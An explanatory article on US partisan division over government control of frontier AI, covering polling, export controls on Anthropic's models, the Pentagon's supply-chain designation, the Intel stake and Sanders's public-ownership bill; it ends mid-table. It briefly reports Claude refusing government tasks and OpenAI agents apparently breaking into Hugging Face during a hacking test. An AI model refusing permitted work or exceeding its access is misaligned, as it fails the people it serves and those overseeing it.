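# Partisan polarisation over government control of AI development

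## What government control and partisan division mean here

Partisan polarisation over government control of AI occurs when political parties move apart on how far the state should decide what AI developers build and release. People disagree about which powers, if any, a government should hold over the companies that make the most capable AI systems. They also disagree about whether Democratic and Republican voters in the United States actually differ over those powers or only sound as if they do.

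### Frontier AI and the argument about the state

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a medical question, while a narrower system might only read X-rays. A model at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary today, so a law about frontier AI has to define which models count, for instance by the amount of computation used to train them. Few companies can afford the chips, electricity and staff needed to build these models. The main builders in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek and Alibaba.

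The most familiar reason for government involvement is safety. A model that finds flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders, and competing companies have a motive to test less than they should. Opponents reply that officials understand the technology less well than its developers, and that rules written early will lock in the wrong tests. The two sides also disagree about jobs and wealth. In the opinion essay *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue that policy should address job losses, the economic risk of concentrated investment in AI, and the political influence of the companies that profit. People who favour less regulation expect AI to raise living standards and regard any delay as harmful.

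Rivalry with China is a national security reason both to guard dangerous models and to let American developers move fast. People on the left and the right also worry that a government able to direct frontier AI could use it to watch citizens or punish companies that displease it.

None of these reasons is inherently partisan. Mehlman and Perault (2024), in *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington*, sorted the participants into "AI regulation optimists", who trusted government to write workable rules, and "AI regulation skeptics", who thought rules would stifle innovation and protect large incumbents from competition. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm whose co-founder is a vocal libertarian, and the Open Markets Institute, a centre of the movement for tougher antitrust law, gave the British Parliament similar warnings that big companies could turn regulation to their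 advantage. In Congress, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican John Thune introduced an AI accountability bill together, although Thune had not backed her earlier bills on competition in the technology sector. Mehlman and Perault called these alliances new and untested. Less than two years later, Sanders and Schneier described AI as an emerging wedge issue for the midterm elections that might divide Trump's own coalition as readily as it divided the parties.

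### Control, with and without ownership

Government control here means any state action that changes who decides how companies build and release frontier AI, or how people use it. A law that makes a developer publish a safety report counts, because the developer can no longer choose to keep its findings private. So do a licence requirement for releasing a model, a condition in a military contract and a government purchase of an entire company. An unconditional research grant does not count. Some writers use the term "soft nationalisation" for the build-up of many such measures without a takeover.

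Ownership is one form of control, but how much control it brings depends on the rights attached to the shares. In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 433.3 million shares in the chipmaker Intel at $20.47 each, a 9.9% stake for about $8.9 billion. The deal gave the government almost no formal say in running the company. Intel described the holding as passive, and the government took no board seat and no governance or information rights. It also agreed to vote with the board on matters put to shareholders, with limited exceptions. The government may well still have informal influence, because it is a regulator and a customer as well as a large shareholder.

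Ten months later the government exercised considerable control over an AI developer without owning shares in it. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had received an order to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The Commerce Department issued the order under export-control law because officials were concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had not provided detailed written support. The company switched both models off for everyone rather than sort users by nationality. According to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of American export controls against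 a particular frontier model on national security grounds. The Commerce Department later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

Someone who opposes "nationalising AI" might readily accept the June order, and someone who wants the public to share in AI profits might be satisfied with passive government shares like those in Intel. Asking either of them whether they support government control would reveal very little about which policies they would accept.

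### The American machinery

A president can issue an executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies, without a vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it the same way. The order must rest on authority that the Constitution or an existing law gives the president, and it cannot authorize spending that Congress has not approved.

Passing a new law is harder, because a bill must get through both the House and the Senate, and opponents in the Senate can hold up most bills by refusing to end debate. Ending debate takes 60 of the 100 senators. Neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010, so an AI bill normally needs votes from both. Certain budget bills are exempt from this rule and need only a simple majority. The president may then veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, so in practice many members of the president's own party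 must vote to override. A policy can therefore fail even when most voters in both parties support it.

Several states have passed their own AI laws. Preemption is the use of a federal rule to block states from making or enforcing theirs. It rests on the constitutional principle that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can write preemption into a statute, or courts can infer it where a company could not obey both laws or where Congress clearly meant federal law alone to govern the whole field. Congress can also set a national minimum that states may exceed.

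An executive order ordinarily cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the order on state AI laws that President Trump signed in December 2025 works indirectly. Sanders and Schneier, who oppose the order, say it directs the administration to sue states that try to regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. Supporters of preempting state laws argue that developers need one national standard instead of fifty. Opponents want states to be free to act as long as Congress does not.

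Preemption is hard to place on a scale from less government to more. A federal law that preempts varying state rules might replace them with a single demanding one, or it might remove them and put nothing in their place. A voter who dislikes regulation could reasonably support the second law and oppose the first, so support for "preemption" does not show whether someone favours government control.

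Most of the available evidence on party division comes from the United States, partly because so many frontier developers are American companies subject to American law. Division is also easier to measure with two large parties, because pollsters can report the difference between the figures for Democrats and Republicans. No single difference measures division in a country with five or six parties in coalition, and a finding about Democrats and Republicans may be a poor guide to how Germans or Indians would divide.

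### Four things that people call polarisation

Suppose a pollster asks about a proposal to require developers to obtain a federal licence before releasing a frontier model. The proposal and all figures about it are invented. The partisan gap, in percentage points, is the share of Democrats who give an answer minus the share of Republicans who give it. A positive gap means Democrats give that answer more often.

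Suppose 78% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans favour the licence. Most people in both parties then support it, though the 18-point gap would give a headline about a partisan divide some basis. A legislator from either party could vote for the licence with the support of most of their party's voters.

If 54% of Democrats favoured the bill, while 43% of Republicans favoured it and 53% opposed it, the parties would have opposite majorities. The gap in support would be only 11 points, smaller than before, but the bill's supporters would be in a much worse political position. The size of the gap does not show whether support in each party is above or below 50%. Undecided respondents can also leave a party without a majority. If 43% of Republicans were in favour, 38% against and 19% unsure, it would be wrong to report opposite majorities.

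Polarisation in the strict sense means that two parties' positions move further apart over time. Measuring it requires asking the same question at least twice, so a single poll cannot show it, however wide the gap between the parties. If support for a policy was 60% among Democrats and 56% among Republicans in one year, and 70% and 46% two years later, the gap grew from 4 points to 24 and the parties polarised. Parties can also polarise while moving in the same direction. If support had instead risen to 85% among Democrats and 65% among Republicans, the gap would have grown to 20 points.

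Dislike of the other party, which political scientists call affective polarisation, is also distinct from disagreement over policy. If 70% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans favoured the licence, the gap would be zero, even if 80% of each party held a very unfavourable view of the other. Such agreement may not last once one party's leader claims the licence as his own.

Surveys have recorded both growing distance and dislike between the parties. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, asked Americans whether poor people "have it easy" because they get government benefits without doing anything in return. Republicans agreed more often than Democrats by 19 points in 1994 and by 38 points in 2014. In the 2014 study, 72% of consistent conservatives had a very unfavourable opinion of the Democratic Party, and 53% of consistent liberals had the same opinion of the Republican Party. The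 figures appear in Salon's *Tea Party phonies* (2014), a polemic against the Republican right that uses them to argue that conservatives drive polarisation. That conclusion is contested, and Pew did not draw it.

### Government in general and government in particular

A person can distrust government and still want more of what it does. *The political beliefs of Americans* (Free and Cantril, 1967) used survey data from 1964 to compare people's views on general principles, such as government interference against individual self-reliance, with their support for particular spending programmes. On the general questions 50% of Americans were conservative, but on the programmes 65% were liberal. Among those with conservative principles, 46% were liberal about programmes and only 26% were conservative. These figures are taken from Salon, which also notes that respondents to the general questions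 heard one statement and agreed or disagreed, a format that inflates agreement, so the exact 50% deserves some caution.

Free (1971), in *Political Beliefs and Public Opinion*, called most Americans "ideologically conservative" but "operationally liberal". Later work, above all Ellis and Stimson's *Ideology in America* (2012), replaced "ideological" with "symbolic". Symbolic ideology is what people say about government in general, including the labels they choose for themselves, while operational ideology is what they say about particular government programmes. To measure the symbolic side, Free and Cantril relied on statements of principle, and Ellis and Stimson mainly on whether people call themselves liberal or conservative.

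Ellis and Stimson illustrate the difference with George W. Bush's attempt to change Social Security, the federal pension system. After winning re-election in 2004, Bush proposed letting younger workers put part of their contributions into private accounts. Republicans had heard approval when they called the system bankrupt, but once there was a plan to change it, large numbers of voters told Congress to leave it alone. The Republican chairman of the Senate Finance Committee declined to schedule hearings. Ellis and Stimson (2009), in *Symbolic ideology in the American electorate*, also found this pattern in a May 1936 poll, in which Gallup asked people whether they would join a Conservative or a Liberal party if there were no others. Conservative won by 53% to 47%, a few months before Franklin Roosevelt won a landslide on a programme he called liberal. They estimate that up to a third of voters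 hold conflicting symbolic and operational views, depending on the measure.

Other scholars accept the mismatch but disagree about what it means. In *Ideological Labels in America*, Claassen, Tucker and Smith asked people for their positions on 14 issues and then for the label they would give each position. Over 30% of Americans showed the familiar pattern of calling their liberal positions conservative, most often on education and welfare spending, but 20% did the reverse. They also describe two objections from earlier research. First, economic and cultural opinions are only loosely related, so a voter who wants generous pensions and traditional morals may call himself conservative without being confused. Second, a label may express attachment to a group more than a belief about policy, in which case there is little reason to expect it to match the person's positions.

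Either objection would change the explanation, but people's answers about government in general would still be a poor guide to their answers about a particular programme. In 2012, according to Salon, 52% of Republicans in the General Social Survey, a long-running academic poll, said the country spent too little on the poor. Two years later, 66% of Republicans told Pew that the poor had it easy.

Questions about government control can be symbolic, such as "Should the government control AI?", or operational, such as "Should a developer have to report a serious safety failure to a federal agency within three days?" If the older pattern holds, Republicans who oppose control in general will often support the reporting rule. But the research behind that expectation dealt with pensions, schools and welfare, which Americans had lived with for decades. Few people have any experience of a federal AI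 rule, so their views on one may be much easier to change.

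## Naming the specific government action

People cannot judge "government control of AI" on its merits unless they know who would do what to which company. The answers to five questions provide most of that information.

1. Who acts? Congress, a president, an agency and a state might all write the same rule, but the four versions would have very different chances of surviving the next election.
2. Under what legal authority? An agency has only the powers that the law gives it, and a company that wants to fight a measure in court will usually start there.
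3. On which companies? The measure might cover every developer above some level of computing power, or a single named firm.
4. What must the company then do differently? The answer has to include what happens if the company refuses.
5. How does the measure end, or who reviews it? It may lapse on a fixed date, fall in court, or last until an official changes his mind.

The invented federal licence is again a useful example, because the proposal as it stands answers only the fourth question, and only loosely. In one version, Congress sets up a licensing office, covers every model trained with more than a stated amount of computation, gives the office 60 days to object, and lets the law expire after five years. In another, the president relies on an old emergency statute, officials choose the companies case by case, and the requirement lasts until they lift it. A pollster could call both versions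 "licensing", but someone might strongly support the first and be alarmed by the second, whichever party held the White House.

### The range of actions

The table lists measures in order, from those that leave decisions with the company to those that transfer them to the state. The order is approximate, because a demanding licence can constrain a company far more than a passive government shareholder does. The third column gives the usual route to each measure in the United States.

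| Action | What changes for the developer | Who can usually do it | Detail that most changes its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | It publishes safety plans or test results | Congress or a state | What it may leave out, and who checks the rest |
| Incident reporting | It tells an agency about serious failures | Congress or a state | What counts as an incident |
| Testing before release | It gives testers early access to a model | An agency by agreement, or Congress by law | Whether testers can stop the release |
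| Licensing | It needs permission to train or release a model | Congress, or an agency with licensing powers | The standard, and the deadline for a decision |
| Liability | It pays for harm that its model causes | Courts, Congress or a state | What a victim has to prove |
| Export controls | It needs a licence before foreigners get the model | The Commerce Department | Whether foreign staff and users at home count |
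| Procurement terms | It accepts conditions in order to sell to the state | Any agency that buys | Whether the terms also bind other contractors |
| Emergency powers | It puts government orders first, or hands over information | The president, under a statute | Which power the president invokes |
| Equity stake | It gains the government as a shareholder | An agency with money, if the company agrees | Voting rights |
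| Special veto share | It needs consent for certain decisions | An agency, often as the price of approving a deal | Which decisions are on the list |
| Pause | It stops training or releasing some models | Congress | What would end it |
| Full ownership | It answers to the state as its only owner | Congress | Who appoints the managers |

Disclosure and incident-reporting rules give outsiders information but leave the company free to release what it likes. A disclosure rule requires reports on a schedule, perhaps with each new model. An incident rule applies only after something has gone wrong, so its effect depends almost entirely on how it defines an incident. In July 2026 OpenAI found that its own agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. A rule that covered only models on sale could miss a case like that.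 Supporters of both measures think officials cannot write sensible rules without the information. Opponents worry that small firms cannot afford the paperwork and that reports could reveal weaknesses to attackers.

In pre-release testing, officials or outside specialists examine a model before customers can use it. In May 2026, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Testers can warn the company about a serious flaw, but they cannot stop the release unless a law gives them that power. Licensing gives the government the power to refuse a release. Supporters point out that medicines and aircraft need approval before sale. Opponents reply that software changes far faster than drugs, and that licences favour large, established companies.

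Liability works through the courts after harm has happened. The developer needs no permission and chooses its own precautions, but pays damages if they fail. This approach appeals to many people who distrust regulators. It works poorly when the damage would exceed everything the company owns, or when nobody can show which model caused it.

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends a controlled item abroad, and giving a foreign national access inside the United States can also count as an export. The June 2026 order against Anthropic was an export control. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, by which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling problems with the release,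 according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that none had to, according to S&P Global (2026). The department ended the requirement on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited his own department's new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

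A company can refuse procurement terms by giving up the sale, but emergency powers can remove that choice. The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets a president make companies put defence orders ahead of other customers and lets the government collect information from industry. President Biden relied on the act in *Executive Order 14110* (2023) to make developers of the largest models report on their training and safety tests, and Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A plan to "use the Defense Production Act on AI" might therefore mean giving the government priority access to a company's computing power, or it might mean only requiring the company to file reports.

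A pause stops the training or release of AI systems above some level of capability. Supporters want time for safety research to catch up, while opponents expect Chinese developers to use that time to overtake American ones. Officials would need a way to check that companies had stopped, and a stated condition for starting again, because a pause without one is a ban.

Ordinary shares give their owner a claim on profits and usually some votes. A special veto share, often called a golden share, may be worth almost nothing as an investment but lets the government block particular decisions. The US government obtained one in US Steel in 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company, and can use it to stop the company from moving its headquarters or shifting production abroad. Even a majority stake can be temporary. After the 2008 crash, the government put nearly $50 billion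 into General Motors for about 60% of the company and later sold its stake at a loss of roughly $10 billion, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025). Full ownership would make the state the only shareholder. If the owners refused to sell, the government would need a law authorising the purchase, and the Constitution would require it to pay a fair price. When reading a plan for "public ownership", such as Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, it helps to check which of these rights the plan includes.

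### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The two sides then failed to agree on how the military could use the company's model, Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. The government then designated the company a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products could compromise the systems that depend on them.

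Hegseth designated one company, Anthropic, a supply chain risk. The government used two statutes, section 3252 of the part of federal law that governs the armed forces and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). In August a federal court in California struck down the section 3252 designation, both as invalid under the statute and as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one.

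In the majority opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design so that it would not do national security tasks. Anthropic had argued that a FASCSA designation requires malice. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that under the law a supplier's actions matter, not its motives, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court still found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also relied on occasions when Claude had refused government tasks, though Anthropic had since fixed those problems.

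The designation lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use Anthropic's products in their work for the department. Other federal agencies can still use those products under this ruling. The designation does not directly order Anthropic to do anything, but it puts considerable practical pressure on the company, which loses customers and could presumably win them back by accepting the military's terms.

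The courts are responsible for review. The panel delayed the effect of its ruling, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Republican presidents nominated all three judges on the panel, including the dissenter, so the split did not follow the nominating president's party.

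### The Intel stake

The government paid for its Intel shares with money it had already promised the company. According to Evertiq's *US government takes 9.9% stake in Intel* (2025), about $5.7 billion came from unpaid grants under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a programme to make military chips. Intel had received another $2.2 billion in CHIPS Act grants earlier.

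Intel agreed to the deal that the Trump administration negotiated, so the question of legal authority differs from the one in the Anthropic case. Officials needed a lawful way to turn grants into a purchase of shares, but not the power to force a sale. The deal is good evidence of this government's willingness to own shares in technology companies, but because Intel makes chips and not frontier models, it is weak evidence of how the government would treat an AI developer.

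Intel has to do very little differently. The one term that clearly constrains it is a warrant, which lets the government buy roughly another 5% of the company at $20 a share if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, the factories that make chips for other firms, drops below 51%. That purchase would reduce existing shareholders' percentage of the company, so the warrant gives Intel a reason to keep the factories. In exchange, the government gave up earlier rights to reclaim grant money and to share in profits (BetaNews, *US government to acquire nearly 10 percent stake in Intel*). In that respect, the shareholding came with fewer conditions than the subsidy it replaced.

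Accounts of the government's voting rights conflict. Lutnick told CNBC that the government would hold non-voting shares, and The Japan Times (2025) also called them nonvoting. But Intel announced that the government had promised to vote with the board, which would mean nothing unless the shares carried votes. In a dispute with other shareholders, the board would already have nearly a tenth of the votes on its side. Intel similarly warned investors that the holding "reduces the voting and other governance rights of stockholders", in a filing quoted in TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal*.

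The warrant lasts five years, but the government can keep the shares until an administration decides to sell them. A later administration could also try to renegotiate the promise about votes.

### The June 2026 order on frontier models

President Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony because he feared that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*. The earlier draft was almost identical. One difference is that it let developers give the government early access to a model for up to 90 days, while the signed text allows up to 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days.

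The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* puts the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security in charge of the work. The director of the National Security Agency decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", using a classified process that measures their ability to carry out advanced cyber operations. Trump cited his general authority under the Constitution and federal law but did not name a statute. He had little need for one because he was instructing his own agencies to design a voluntary scheme.

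The order does not require developers to do anything and sets no penalty for staying out. They may ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. Because trusted partners are meant to get a model early, officials could see it well over 30 days before the public does. The law firm King & Spalding described the window slightly differently, as up to 30 days before public release. The order has no end date and gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

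The agencies had 60 days to turn this into a working framework, and they finished one in August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed-source models, whose developers do not publish the underlying files, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had still not published the framework by 10 September.

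People disagree even about what kind of action this is. The Associated Press called it an order on oversight of AI. The White House denied that it was conducting oversight, saying such overreach would chill free speech and innovation. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that a voluntary framework could become the foundation for something stronger. All three descriptions are defensible, but none is as informative as the fact that companies may decline to take part.

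Section 3(c) might also have reassured a developer too much, since it rules out reading that part of the order as authority for mandatory licensing. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department imposed its licence requirement on Anthropic. The requirement was legally consistent with the order because section 3(c) limits only its own part, and another clause preserves every agency's existing powers, including those under export law. A developer who had asked about legal authority would have known this in advance.

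### When the name still misleads

Even a fairly specific name can cover more than one action. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) is a fair headline for the September ruling, but by then "the blacklisting" meant two designations, and a court in California had struck one of them down a month earlier. The California case raised different issues from the Washington one. It was largely about whether officials had punished a company for speaking out, and the Washington judges said they did not disagree with its conclusions.

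The phrase "the Pentagon's action against Anthropic" covers both a decision about what to buy and a restriction on others. The Pentagon could have refused Anthropic's terms, ended the contract and bought another company's model. The designation went further by restricting what its contractors may use. Many people who think the military should decide how to use what it buys could still object to that restriction. A pollster who asked whether they supported the Pentagon's action would get one answer to two questions. Pollsters can avoid this by dividing a proposal until each of the five questions has a single answer.

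The other common mistake is to name an action without saying how it is enforced. "Testing before release" accurately describes the June order, but a listener will probably assume that the order keeps models that fail the test off the market, which it does not. People may also assume that a federal framework for dangerous models requires companies to report accidents, but the August version has no process for companies to report incidents publicly, according to another Axios *Scoop* (2026). The White House accord that six companies joined in the autumn poses the same problem, because they accepted its deadlines for internal controls and outside auditors voluntarily.

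It helps to ask what would happen if a company refused to comply. It might pay a fine, lose a contract, face a court order, suffer bad publicity, or carry on as before. The size of a penalty matters too. Suppose a law required developers to report serious incidents within three days and set a $10,000 fine for failing to do so. A company with billions of dollars in revenue could choose to pay the fine and keep the incident quiet. Supporters who campaigned for "mandatory incident reporting" would then have a law by that name that did very little to make such companies report.

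Sometimes nobody outside the government can answer the five questions. The test for a covered frontier model is classified. The Commerce Department did not publish its June letter to Anthropic when it sent it, so early legal analysis, including Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), had to rely on the company's description. Companies that saw the August framework at a White House meeting could not photograph it and were working largely from memory. In such cases the accurate answer is "unknown", and guessing at the president's motives instead would turn the argument back to him.

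### Soft nationalisation

Naming actions one at a time can obscure their combined effect, because a series of modest measures can add up to a great deal of state power. The 2024 paper that introduced the term "soft nationalisation" examined this accumulation. It responded mainly to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who had predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would gather frontier AI research into a single national project, like the one that built the atomic bomb.

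The researchers start from the position of the United States. Private American companies lead the field, advanced AI will matter to military power, and American governments of both parties treat technological superiority as a security interest. Officials will therefore want more say over these companies as the models improve. Officials have many ways to get it, which the researchers sorted into thirteen groups, including monitoring, limits on customers, security rules, staff vetting and shareholding. An administration can pick the few that address its present worry and add others when the worry grows. On this view, a complete takeover would rarely be needed. It would also be very hard to carry out, because several of the companies or their parents are worth more than a trillion dollars each, their AI work is integrated with the rest of their business, and shareholders and many politicians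 would fight it.

The researchers did not rule out seizure. In one of their scenarios, a small biotechnology company accidentally discovers a method that makes lethal viruses easy to design. The government takes over the company and restricts similar research elsewhere, but leaves the wider AI industry in private hands.

Critics replied that cost, legal difficulty and a preference for free markets would stop a government that regarded AI as one more important industry, but might not stop one that believed a company was close to building something that could overturn the balance of power, or something its makers could not control. They argued that a frightened enough government would find the money and pass the laws, and that the result would be nationalisation or look just like it. The researchers responded that a state can control AI without owning it. If it can already secure the models,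 direct their military uses and keep them from rivals, it is unclear what ownership would add to justify the legal and political difficulty. The researchers also expected alarm to build over several years, during which officials would try milder measures first.

Events since 2024 broadly resemble this forecast. Different parts of the government have tested models by agreement, taken shares in a chipmaker, required a licence for two named models and told contractors to avoid a supplier. Nvidia and AMD must also pay the government a percentage of their AI chip sales in China, according to TechRepublic. No agency has taken over a frontier developer.

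The forecast of steadily rising control fits the record less well. Trump cancelled Biden's reporting requirement, cut the proposed access period from 90 days to 30, and lifted the export controls on Anthropic within three weeks. The dispute over Claude also began with contract terms, not with the discovery of a new danger. The record cannot settle the argument with the critics, because they were describing a government far more alarmed than this one has been so far. Both sides were also thinking almost entirely about security. Shares give the public a claim on the profits of AI, which no licence or testing agreement provides, so people can want state ownership without fearing the technology.

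## The arguments over public ownership and who makes them

In June 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, proposed that the public own half of every large AI company in the United States. Party membership was a poor predictor of the positions people took that week. Within two days a Democratic senator had said the idea sounded "communist". By the end of the week the Republican president was talking warmly about a public share in the same companies, a few hours after his former AI adviser had warned against nationalisation.

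### From Sanders's speech to the Nvidia remarks

The idea of a public stake predates Sanders's plan. In February 2025 Trump signed an order calling for a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, but he did not mention AI, as Leddy noted in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pitched a government shareholding to Trump in early 2025, according to reporting by the news site NOTUS that Ma (2026) summarised in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. In April 2026 OpenAI published a formal proposal for a fund that would give citizens a stake in growth from AI.

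Sanders set out his own plan on 1 June 2026, in a Senate speech and a New York Times essay. Altman asked to see him and spent nearly an hour in his office that week. According to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *On public ownership in AI, Trump and Bernie Sanders find common ground*, Altman said he also wanted the public to hold shares in AI companies but could not support a 50% stake. Sanders's staff said afterwards that Altman had not committed to any of the senator's main points.

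On 4 June NOTUS reported that senior officials had held preliminary talks with AI executives about companies voluntarily giving shares to the government, with the returns perhaps going to households as dividends. Accounts differ on who took part. Trump said he had spoken to all the companies, while Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) described Anthropic as not participating.

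Trump confirmed the general idea to reporters on 5 June. He described a "partnership" in which the public would receive "pieces" of the companies, and said people would like AI better as a result. He did not say what percentage the public would receive, whether the government or individual citizens would hold the shares, or whether the shares would carry votes. News outlets nevertheless ran several headlines saying that he and Sanders agreed.

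Sanders released the text of his bill on 18 June. Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress, although the general idea of sharing AI profits had supporters in the industry and in both parties. On 22 June Trump was still pursuing stakes and said "it would make 'em rich", referring to the public (Hale, 2026). In early July the Financial Times reported that Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company contribute 5% to the US government (Moon, 2026).

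The midterm elections in November gave Democrats control of Congress from January 2027. Later that month Trump said it was "probably not too late" for the government to take a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia, though Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* found no sign of earlier talks. By then the government held stakes in 41 companies, according to a count by the libertarian Cato Institute cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Its examples include steel, minerals and chip companies, but no frontier AI developer. On 2 December Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech. He plans to reintroduce a bill next year to suspend advanced AI development, according to an Axios report cited in HotNews.ro's *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională*.

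### What the Sanders bill would do

The bill, which the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders published as the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics or large AI models. A model counts as large if its training used at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold the Treasury would adjust every year. These definitions extend well beyond the frontier developers. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) lists Tesla, Waymo, Nvidia and Dell among the companies that would have to pay. The libertarian magazine says the $200 million test includes money from all sources, but the bill counts only receipts from the AI businesses.

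Companies would pay the tax in shares instead of cash. Each would have to issue enough new shares for the Treasury to end up with half of the total. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to issue 100 more because 50 new ones would give the government only a third. An investor who owned ten of the original shares would keep them, but their stake would fall from 10% to 5%. The government would also get half of each class of share, so if a founder keeps control through shares with extra votes, the government would receive an equal number of those shares.

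Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but if the company later issued 20 shares to its staff, it would owe the government another 20 to keep the public share at half. Companies that also run other businesses, such as Google, would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business, and the public would own half of the AI business and none of the others.

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would hold the shares, cast all their votes and fill as many board seats as they allowed. Its representatives would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency, even where doing so cost the company money, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. The president would appoint the seven commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could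 belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for neglect, inefficiency or misconduct.

Each year the fund could pay out 5% of its average market value, after costs, for direct payments and for services such as health care and housing. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's office estimated that the payments would start at more than $1,000 for everyone in America. That matches 5% of $7 trillion, or $350 billion, divided among about 340 million people. The payment would be yearly, although Reason's headline says it would be monthly.

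The payments are less certain than the estimate suggests. Congress would have to approve them, and no payment could require the fund to sell shares. Most of the cash would therefore have to come from company dividends, and some of the best-known companies lose money. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026 and that xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025. Profitable companies such as Nvidia could pay something, but 5% of the whole fund every year is a lot to expect from dividends. The $7 trillion figure also assumes share prices would hold up after the bill passed, which Reason doubts.

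### What a vote adds to a share

Suppose an AI company has 100 shares with one vote each. Its founder owns 60 and outside investors own 40, so the founder can win any vote that needs a simple majority. Under the Sanders bill, the company issues 100 more shares to the government. The government then has 50% of the votes, the founder 30% and the investors 20%.

The founder now wants to sell the company to a rival. The sale needs more than half of all votes. Even if every investor agrees, the founder can collect only 100 of the 200 votes, so the government can block the sale alone. To pass a proposal of its own, the government would need the vote of at least one other share. If the government's shares carried no votes, the founder would again have 60 of 100 votes, and the sale would go ahead.

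In the last column of the table, the founder and investors give the government a smaller stake, five of the original 100 shares.

| What the government wants | 50% with votes | 50% without votes | 5% with votes |
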